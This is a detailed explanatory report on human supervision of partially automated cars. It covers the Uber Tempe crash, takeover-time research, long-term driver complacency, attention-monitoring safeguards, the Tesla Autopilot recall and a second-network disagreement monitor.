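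| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
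| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Gives up control | Begins to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but it discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

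They had also set it to hold back hard braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. When police drove the same car along the road at night, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

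The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including a closed course where motorised dummies simulated pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded, and had won a performance award a few months earlier.

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

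A vigilance decrement, in which attention fades over time, can't be the main explanation, because the driver divided her attention from the start. The show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called this prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The NTSB had no independent measure of how much she trusted the car, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies, but complacency is still a plausible interpretation. After 73 runs, watching a show may have seemed safe when it would not have on the first day. The NTSB also says that people are worse at detecting failures when a system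 rarely fails. That claim is reasonable, although the gauge experiment found no such effect between its two levels of reliability.

Other operators used phones too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. There may have been more, because supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras that faced the operators, usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

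Uber had also removed a safeguard, the second person in each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road while another made notes about the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator so that it could run more cars. A new tablet made the note-taking simpler, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. A second person might also have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

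Volvo, which made the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking as another safeguard, but Uber's system turned it off whenever the self-driving software was on, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

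The crash shows that a trained professional can stop watching even when watching is her whole job. We can't judge from one crash how well training works on average, because nobody counts the deaths that training prevents. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Other kinds of training may do better. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised detecting signals over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. This training might be hard to copy on the road because the software's errors take many forms. Training with frequent staged failures might also help, because people who practise with frequent signals keep some of the benefit when signals become rare.

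When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it expanded its operator training to cover distraction and put a second operator back in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, and it kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

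## What it takes to regain control

The Uber operator in Tempe looked up before the impact, but too late to prevent it. After looking up, a driver who is taking over still has to work out what is happening, decide what to do, get hands and feet to the controls and steady the car.

### From noticing to steady driving

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears a warning, or sees or feels that something is wrong | When the eyes first move |
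| Look up | Turns to the road | When the eyes reach the road |
| Understand | Works out where the danger is and whether the car will deal with it | Very little directly |
| Choose | Decides whether to brake, steer or leave the car alone | Mirror checks, at most |
| Move | Puts hands on the wheel and feet near the pedals | When the hands touch the wheel |
| Stabilise | Steers or brakes, then settles the car on a safe path | Hard braking, large steering movements, near misses |

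These steps overlap, and drivers often reach for the wheel before they understand the danger. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that people take about the same time to get their hands ready in different situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. Having hands on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver knows what to do.

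For this reason, the review measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate action. A common threshold is turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. Takeover time does not reflect whether the action was a good one, so a driver who swerves blindly into the next lane after 1.5 seconds has a shorter time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes safely after three.

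### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest pooled estimate of takeover time. It combined 129 studies of features at Level 2 and above, with 4,556 participants, and found an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels almost 80 metres in that time.

Each of the 520 figures is the average takeover time, or an estimate of it, for a group of people in one experimental condition. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues' review mistakenly describes them as individual takeovers, which vary more than group averages do.

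Takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds in Level 2 conditions and 2.80 seconds in conditions at Level 3 or above. This doesn't mean that Level 2 is safer, because participants in the Level 3 experiments were more often busy with something else and usually had more time to respond.

People can take far longer when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph in ordinary motorway conditions (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels half a mile in the longest of those times. The researchers advised designers to allow for the whole range, not just the average (Claims Journal, 2017).

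The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average response time doesn't show how slow they are. If a car gave ten seconds' warning and 1 driver in 100 needed longer, a fleet that made 10,000 takeover requests a day would have 100 drivers a day who were not ready in time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't show how likely a crash is, partly because the studies left out people who never responded.

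### What changes the time

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing one experiment with another.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
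| Other traffic present* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request by sound, compared with a visual one alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take much longer to regain control when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen, because they have to put the phone down and move an arm back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible. Heavier traffic also slows drivers because they have more to check. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

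Fatigue is harder to assess. The meta-analysis has no measure of drowsiness or how long people had been riding, because many studies did not record them. The comparison with closed eyes is the nearest substitute, but someone who closes their eyes on instruction can still be fully awake.

The time budget is the time between the warning and the hazard or other situation that the software can't handle. Drivers with a longer budget respond more slowly, which is usually good because they check the mirrors and adjust their position before acting. Drivers with very little time often brake or steer too hard. Takeover time therefore depends in large part on how quickly drivers think they need to act.

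Drivers who have more time before a hazard take longer to regain control, but the added delay is small compared with the added time. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which the review lists, drivers who had 3 seconds took over in 2.07 seconds on average, leaving less than a second before the hazard. Those who had 15 seconds took over in 3.08 seconds, leaving almost 12.

Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the takeover buffer. The driver needs it for the last step, stabilising the car. They subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten experiments, and found an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds. By that estimate, touching the controls takes less than a third of the time a driver needs.

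The 6-second figure is a rough guide, because it depends on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. In five of the ten experiments, they compared only two budgets and favoured the longer one each time. If they had also tried 12 seconds, they might have recommended that.

### Where "five to eight seconds" comes from

According to TechRadar's *That's where the danger lies* (2026), Krikorian argues in his essay that drivers need five to eight seconds "to mentally reengage" after the software hands back control. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 to 230 metres in that time.

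The figure of five to eight seconds probably comes from a simulator experiment at Stanford University with 27 participants. This is a guess based on the matching numbers, but Experientia's blog post about the experiment, *Taking back control of an autonomous car takes five to eight seconds*, has the same figure in its title. In the experiment, the automation stopped driving 2, 5 or 8 seconds before the car reached a hazard. Few people in the two-second group got past it safely.

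The experimenters chose those three intervals in advance, so the result does not show that minds take five to eight seconds to re-engage. Liang and colleagues' review lists an experiment by Mok and colleagues with the same intervals and gives 5 seconds as its recommended time budget. If 5 seconds was enough and 2 was not, the minimum for that hazard could be anywhere in between. The speed was only 72 km/h, so 5 seconds amounted to 100 metres of road.

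How long drivers need also depends on what they were doing beforehand. *Emergency, Automation Off* used the same three intervals with 30 people who were watching a video. *Tunneled In* (2017) used them again, this time before a curve, and concluded that people actively doing another task need longer. So five to eight seconds is a reasonable rule of thumb for an abrupt loss of automation, but it is not a measured recovery time or a safe maximum.

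The figure is also easy to misapply to real crashes. TechRadar discusses a Tesla Cybertruck that hit an overpass barrier, where the driver's lawyer accepts that she switched the software off just before impact. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that she did so four seconds before the crash, according to the car's logs. That is less than Krikorian's minimum, but a driver who switches the software off has usually noticed a problem already, so her takeover began earlier. Nobody can tell from the four seconds when she noticed the problem, or whether the software had already made the crash unavoidable.

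### When the car gives no warning

Most takeover experiments start with a request from the car, as a Level 3 feature would give. A driver supervising a Level 2 feature also has to deal with errors that the software doesn't detect, which researchers call silent failures. If the driver takes two seconds to notice one, a car at 65 mph travels 58 metres towards danger before the driver can begin to respond.

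In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test how drivers respond when automated steering fails without warning. The car drove itself into a bend, then began to steer slightly too much or too little, as it might if the software followed the wrong line on the road. The errors ranged from negligible to large enough to take the car off the road quickly. Drivers had to pull a paddle behind the steering wheel if they thought the car would leave its lane.

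Drivers responded more slowly and less consistently when the error was small. A gentle drift gives them more time, but it is harder to notice, so they lose some of that time. In half of the experiment, drivers also had to listen for particular letters and count them. This mental load affected their responses even though their eyes were free to watch the road.

The team used the results to build a statistical model of how quickly different people would respond, and it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The real rates may be even higher. Every 15-second trial contained an error, so the participants were expecting one, unlike someone whose car has driven well for months.

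Another simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, found that drivers generally cannot be relied on to spot a malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. It recommends that the car warn the driver before a bend it might not manage. Such a warning would help where the software can predict its limits, for instance from the sharpness of a bend on a map, but not where the software cannot detect its error.

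### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a Volvo test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, shows that a takeover can fail even after the driver has noticed the problem. The 21 drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car. For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later went through the recordings to see when each driver reacted.

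Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car around a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped simulate near-perfect automation. The experimenters had told participants to supervise throughout and explained that the system might not handle objects in the lane. Participants also got a reminder whenever they looked away too much.

After 30 minutes, the Volvo came over a crest and the object was visible about 200 metres ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swung out of the lane when the Volvo was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the object. The Volvo did not brake or give any warning.

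Most drivers showed surprise more than seven seconds before reaching the object, so they had noticed something unusual. All the drivers who avoided it had their hands on the wheel and were steering at least one second before they would have reached it. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how often they crashed. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The rule might still help with other errors, such as a sudden wrong turn of the wheel, which a driver holding it could resist by reflex.

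Trust made a much larger difference. After the test, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, and none of the other 30 did. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the experimenters had told them it might not.

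Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers were waiting for the car to brake. An obstacle looks bigger as it gets closer, and someone driving by hand reacts once it appears to grow too fast. Someone who expects the car to brake waits longer before acting. On this account, the failure is in how drivers understand the situation and choose what to do, which neither an eye tracker nor a steering-wheel sensor can observe directly.

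One weakness in the evidence on trust is that drivers gave their ratings after hitting or missing the object. Someone who had just crashed might exaggerate their earlier trust to explain why they did nothing. The test was also safer than a real road, with an experimenter and a safety driver on board, so some participants may have assumed that someone would keep them from harm. Even so, the finding that people can watch a hazard and do nothing is a strong objection to judging readiness by where a driver is looking.

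### Matching the warning to the driver

A fixed time budget suits some drivers better than others. Many experiments use seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives ten on the road, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. They propose that the car should estimate how long this driver will take in this situation and then add a buffer:

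time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver predicted to respond in 2 seconds would get 7.5 seconds' warning, and one predicted to need 5 seconds would get 10.5. If every driver got a very long warning, some might mistake the early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it.

To choose the buffer, the team ran a simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h and then steered round a collision ahead. The warning always came seven seconds before the collision, but this worked less well in denser traffic, where drivers braked harder, came closer to crashing and felt less safe. Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds.

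That last result doesn't show whether extra time helps a slow driver. Everyone had seven seconds, so the drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were the ones who responded fastest, within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have driven better because they were more alert or skilled. To test whether extra time helps, the experimenters would have to give slow drivers more of it. They did ask people how much time they would have liked, but a preference is weaker evidence than a safer takeover.

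The car also has to predict takeover time before it gives the warning. Liang and colleagues' review rates steering-wheel and pedal sensors as well tested for this, along with data on traffic and road conditions. It describes cameras that track the driver's gaze as ready for use in one passage and as an emerging method in another. Heart-rate and other body sensors are less proven, and movement can disturb their readings.

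More sensors may not solve the problem. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers had to deal with either a pedestrian or a crash scene while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The team recorded their skin response, heart rhythm and brain activity. The type of hazard affected the takeover most, with longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians, while the other tasks had smaller effects. A car that monitored only its driver would therefore miss the most important influence. It would also need to recognise the hazard, and its inability to do so may be why the driver has to take over.

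Sensor range also limits how early a car can warn its driver. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it can give ten seconds' notice only if it detects the problem from that distance or learns of it from a map or another vehicle. Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers would gain more from longer-range sensors and from preparing drivers than from inventing new kinds of alert.

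### How far simulator results carry over

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. More realistic equipment did not significantly change takeover times, but simulators don't put anyone in danger, and Zhang and colleagues think this could make people respond more slowly than they would on a road. They expect the direction of an effect to carry over better than its size, so holding a phone should slow real drivers too, though perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

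Liang and colleagues' review includes 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with an average response time of 1.14 seconds. These drivers seem to have responded faster than people in simulators, but they were probably trained staff who were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is reading or half asleep would respond.

Experiments can also underestimate takeover times, because participants know that a takeover is coming and many do several in a row. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got a request every 30 to 45 seconds. In *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government study with 97 drivers, the request to take over before roadworks came after two to four minutes. On a real motorway, an on-call driver might have been watching a film for an hour before getting a request.

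## How drivers change over months of use, and whether safeguards help

A simulator session lasts a few hours at most, so it can't show how people behave once supervised driving has become part of their commute. A few research teams have lent people cars fitted with cameras and recorded their driving for several weeks. The recordings suggest that many drivers pay less attention as they get used to the software. But the samples are small, and the studies reach different conclusions about how much of the decline the automation causes.

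### The first weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 each for four weeks. The cars had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) looked for two signs of inattention: handling a phone or other electronics, and taking both hands off the wheel. The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to do these things.

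*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS first published lower figures, which news reports may still repeat, but corrected them after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video.

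The paper compares odds, so "17 times" probably doesn't mean 17 times the probability. If drivers at first had both hands off the wheel 1 per cent of the time, multiplying the odds by 17 would raise that to about 15 per cent, and a starting figure of 10 per cent would rise to about 65 per cent. The study had only ten drivers, so one or two who took to driving hands-free could account for much of the increase. The rise in phone use is more worrying, because a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

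Drivers using only adaptive cruise control were no more inattentive than when driving by hand, and sometimes less so, probably because they still had to steer, which is hard to do without looking. But the evidence is weak, because only four of the ten drivers used cruise control alone once they knew the car, and they did so rarely. Another ten volunteers drove a Range Rover Evoque that had only cruise control. IIHS at first reported that they looked at or picked up their phones more as the month went on, though they didn't text more. The team left these drivers out of the final paper because it had not rechecked their video in the same way.

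In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers, and compared the first two weeks with the last two. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist increased over the month. The third group did a lot of both from the beginning, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that these drivers spent much of their time on roads where the software works well. If so, trouble-free driving erodes attention more than the number of weeks does. Better software would then speed up the decline, because it works well on more roads.

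The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research organisation, published a larger study with a less simple result. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained 30 people who had never used such automation, then tested them with and without it on two stretches of highway. The participants commuted in the cars for six to eight weeks before repeating the test. While driving, they did a detection task, responding to small signals unrelated to the traffic. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their attention.

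In the first test, people appeared to pay more attention with the automation on than when they drove by hand, perhaps because new users were wary of the software and watched it closely. After the weeks of commuting, their attention under automation had fallen, at least on the easier road. Brain recordings did not show the same pattern, and the doubts Biondi and colleagues raised about on-road detection tasks apply here too. An unfamiliar dashboard display could also slow a driver's responses without making anyone safer.

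During the commutes, drivers used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time, but they used it less when driving was demanding. The cars warned them more often as the weeks passed. Drivers also did more unrelated things at the wheel, but this increase was not clearly larger with the automation on than with it off. Strayer and colleagues conclude that people may simply have grown comfortable with multitasking in these cars.

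Another possibility is that habits learned under automation carry over into manual driving. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long looks away from the road after they went back to steering by hand. If the same thing happened in the AAA Foundation's cars, comparing automated with manual driving would understate the harm. A group that drove the same cars without ever using the automation would help separate the two explanations.

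None of these trials lasted longer than eight weeks. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers, who had owned their current cars for 2.3 years on average, and found that over-reliance and complacency were common. But the interviews covered features from reversing cameras to lane centring, and some participants had hardly used them, so the interviews are weak evidence about supervised driving in particular.

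### Tesla drivers who stayed ready

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence against a general decline. Drivers in this MIT study used Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 feature that combines adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, for 34.8 per cent of their miles. The team examined 18,928 disengagements and judged that 8,729 involved a "tricky situation", one that could have turned dangerous.

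According to a summary by Rei in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated trouble in 90.6 per cent of tricky situations and reacted promptly in another 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other". The team recorded no missed or slow responses. It called this ability "functional vigilance", which includes choosing sensibly where to use Autopilot and reacting in time.

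If none of about 8,700 situations went wrong, the true rate of misses is below about 1 in 2,900 by a standard statistical rule of thumb, which would be an excellent record for any human supervisor. However, the study counted only occasions when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver was reading a message while the car drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed on and the lapse was not recorded. The data also contained no crashes, but roughly 113,000 miles on Autopilot is too short a distance to expect many serious ones.

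Edward Niedermeyer raises other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, though he admits that friction with Fridman may affect his view. The wider MIT project recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts are common, and enthusiasts may drive carefully for a study that could vindicate the product. Other participants borrowed MIT's cars after the project checked their driving and criminal records and gave them more training than a buyer gets.

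The age of the software matters more, because a tricky situation came up about once every 13 miles on Autopilot, so drivers had constant reminders that the software needed watching. Fridman and colleagues suggested that the software's flaws may have helped keep people alert, and that attention might fade over longer periods than they had studied. Their results are good evidence that motivated people can supervise software that often needs help, but not that the same people would stay ready if it needed help once a year.

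Niedermeyer also quotes Elon Musk as saying that the drivers in serious Autopilot accidents are almost always experienced users who have become complacent. Musk had access to far more crash data than any outside researcher. But experienced users presumably drive most of the miles on Autopilot, so they would have most of the crashes even if their attention never changed.

### What happens when drivers step in

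*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides a much larger and newer set of real takeovers, drawn from 16,446 twenty-second clips of 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars were fitted with openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts can add to an ordinary car, but the factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips. Removing planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, left 6,206 takeovers to analyse.

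In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the software switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is a common way to switch the software off, so acting first does not necessarily mean the driver foresaw a problem.

Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the software switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

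This doesn't prove that the drivers acted too late, because any car keeps gaining on the one ahead until its brakes have slowed it enough, and people tend to step in when things are getting worse. The researchers estimate that about half of the closing conflicts were over within 2.1 seconds. But a car is often still heading into danger after the driver takes over, so a safety system needs to keep monitoring beyond that point.

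Wang and Zhou also found signs that drivers had been watching. They built a model of how people in the recordings braked by hand and applied it to the moments before takeovers. Drivers were more likely to step in when the automated car was closing on another vehicle faster than the model predicted for a human driver. Drivers may have been comparing the car's behaviour with what they would have done. However, adding this measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly.

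The cameras faced the road, so the clips don't show what the drivers were looking at. The data also can't show how often drivers failed to step in when they should have. People who install their own driving software may not resemble ordinary owners.

### How a car checks its driver

Car makers try to stop attention from declining with safeguards that measure what the driver is doing and respond when it looks wrong.

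| Safeguard | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel sensor | Detects the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel | A driver can hold the wheel and look elsewhere |
| Cabin camera | Tracks the driver's face and eyes | Sunglasses, a hat or darkness can hide the eyes, and the driver may be daydreaming |
| Escalating alerts | Start with a message and become louder or more insistent | A driver can answer each alert and then look away again |
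| Lockout | Stops the driver from using the feature for a while | Acts only after a long lapse |

An owner of an early Tesla Model 3 wrote in Scientific American that in most situations the car let him keep his hands off the wheel for three minutes before it showed increasingly urgent warnings. At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time. If he ignored the warnings, Autopilot shut off.

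To study how people adapt to such a system, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 drivers new to partial automation as they used Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over the month, the drivers responded faster to alerts, so fewer alerts escalated to the more urgent stages. They also looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities and set off more first alerts. Sixteen times, a driver ignored the alerts for so long that the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot, although these lockouts became less common later in the month.

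The drivers had learned how long they could look away before the car alerted them. Suppose a car gives its first alert after 20 seconds and locks the driver out 15 seconds later. Someone who touches the wheel one second after each alert can spend most of the trip on the phone without ever being locked out, and their responses will still be excellent by the usual measures.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that people adapt to the limits a car sets, so stricter limits could produce safer habits. Fewer lockouts and quicker responses show that the safeguards changed behaviour. But every driver in the study had them, so nobody can tell how much worse the same people would have been without them. The results mainly show that drivers learn to satisfy whatever the car measures, so it is important that the car measures the right thing.

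A camera that follows the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention than a steering-wheel sensor does. Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera since 2024, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. But Tesla's manual says camera monitoring will not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone in British Columbia filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed that the software was driving.

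Better cameras might catch sleeping drivers, but not those who watch a hazard and do nothing, as some did on Volvo's test track.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order car makers to recall unsafe vehicles, reached a harsh verdict on Autopilot's safeguards. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises its review of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault or the data were too thin. The other 467 fell into three groups:

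- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the driver's own steering had accidentally switched off the lane keeping.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long drivers had to react in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. Five seconds is almost twice the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. Yet in 82 per cent of 135 crashes with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

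These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with software that would operate almost anywhere. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role.

Crash reports leave out the errors that drivers corrected, while Fridman and colleagues had no crashes in their data. Both sets of findings can therefore be true, because drivers might catch thousands of problems for every one they miss, and the few they miss can still be fatal.

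In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, all the US models with Autopilot, for a software update. Digital Trends reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. According to Tesla's description, quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, the update added more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to switch the steering on and off, extra checks away from motorways and near traffic controls, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. By July 2025, 2,002,587 cars, or 98.6 per cent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025).

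That figure shows only that the update reached the cars. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and on the same day opened a new one into whether the remedy worked, partly because updated cars had crashed. NHTSA noted in a letter to Tesla that one change, which let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the control, was not the default on cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new attention checks after releasing them. A Digital Trends timeline from October 2026 lists the opening of this investigation but no result.

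### Steering that drivers can correct

The 111 crashes after accidental switch-offs suggest a different kind of remedy. When a driver turned the wheel, Autopilot first resisted, then stopped steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. Some drivers apparently didn't realise they now had to steer. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

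Most of these crashes belong to c, the harmful corrections, in the formula for failures. The software was keeping the car in its lane, and the driver's input led to the car leaving it. The driver may have been trying to help, for instance by moving away from a lorry.

The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, pausing lane centring and then resuming it automatically. NHTSA argues that Tesla's design can discourage people from taking part in the driving, because they lose the assistance every time they do. The argument is sensible, and shared steering should at least prevent some confusion about who is in control. But NHTSA compared designs and did not measure how much the rival ones improved drivers' attention or reduced crashes.

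### Telling drivers to pay attention

These studies provide little evidence about whether instruction before use works, though it is cheap and almost everyone recommends it. Strayer and colleagues trained all 30 of their drivers, so they had no untrained group for comparison. The drivers' attention still declined on the easy road. On Volvo's test track, some drivers hit the obstacle despite a warning beforehand. Instruction may correct false beliefs about the software without changing what people come to expect after half an hour of faultless driving.

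Drivers also get messages about the system from its name and from Elon Musk's public remarks. NHTSA objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas rivals use words such as "assist". Digital Trends reported that when asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. Tesla has offered to call the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry called the original name misleading.

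### A second network that disagrees

A car could alert drivers when they need to look, instead of requiring them to watch constantly. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues built a system to do this without access to Tesla's software. They trained a separate neural network on video from 420 hours of Autopilot driving to predict how the car should steer. Their system added up the differences between the network's steering and Autopilot's over one second, and raised a flag if the total passed a threshold. Two systems trained separately should often make different mistakes, so disagreement is a sign that one of them may be wrong.

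The flag predicted whether Autopilot would disengage within the next five seconds with 90.4 per cent accuracy, in a test where half the moments came just before a disengagement. Such moments are rare on a real drive, so the flag is less useful than its accuracy makes it sound.

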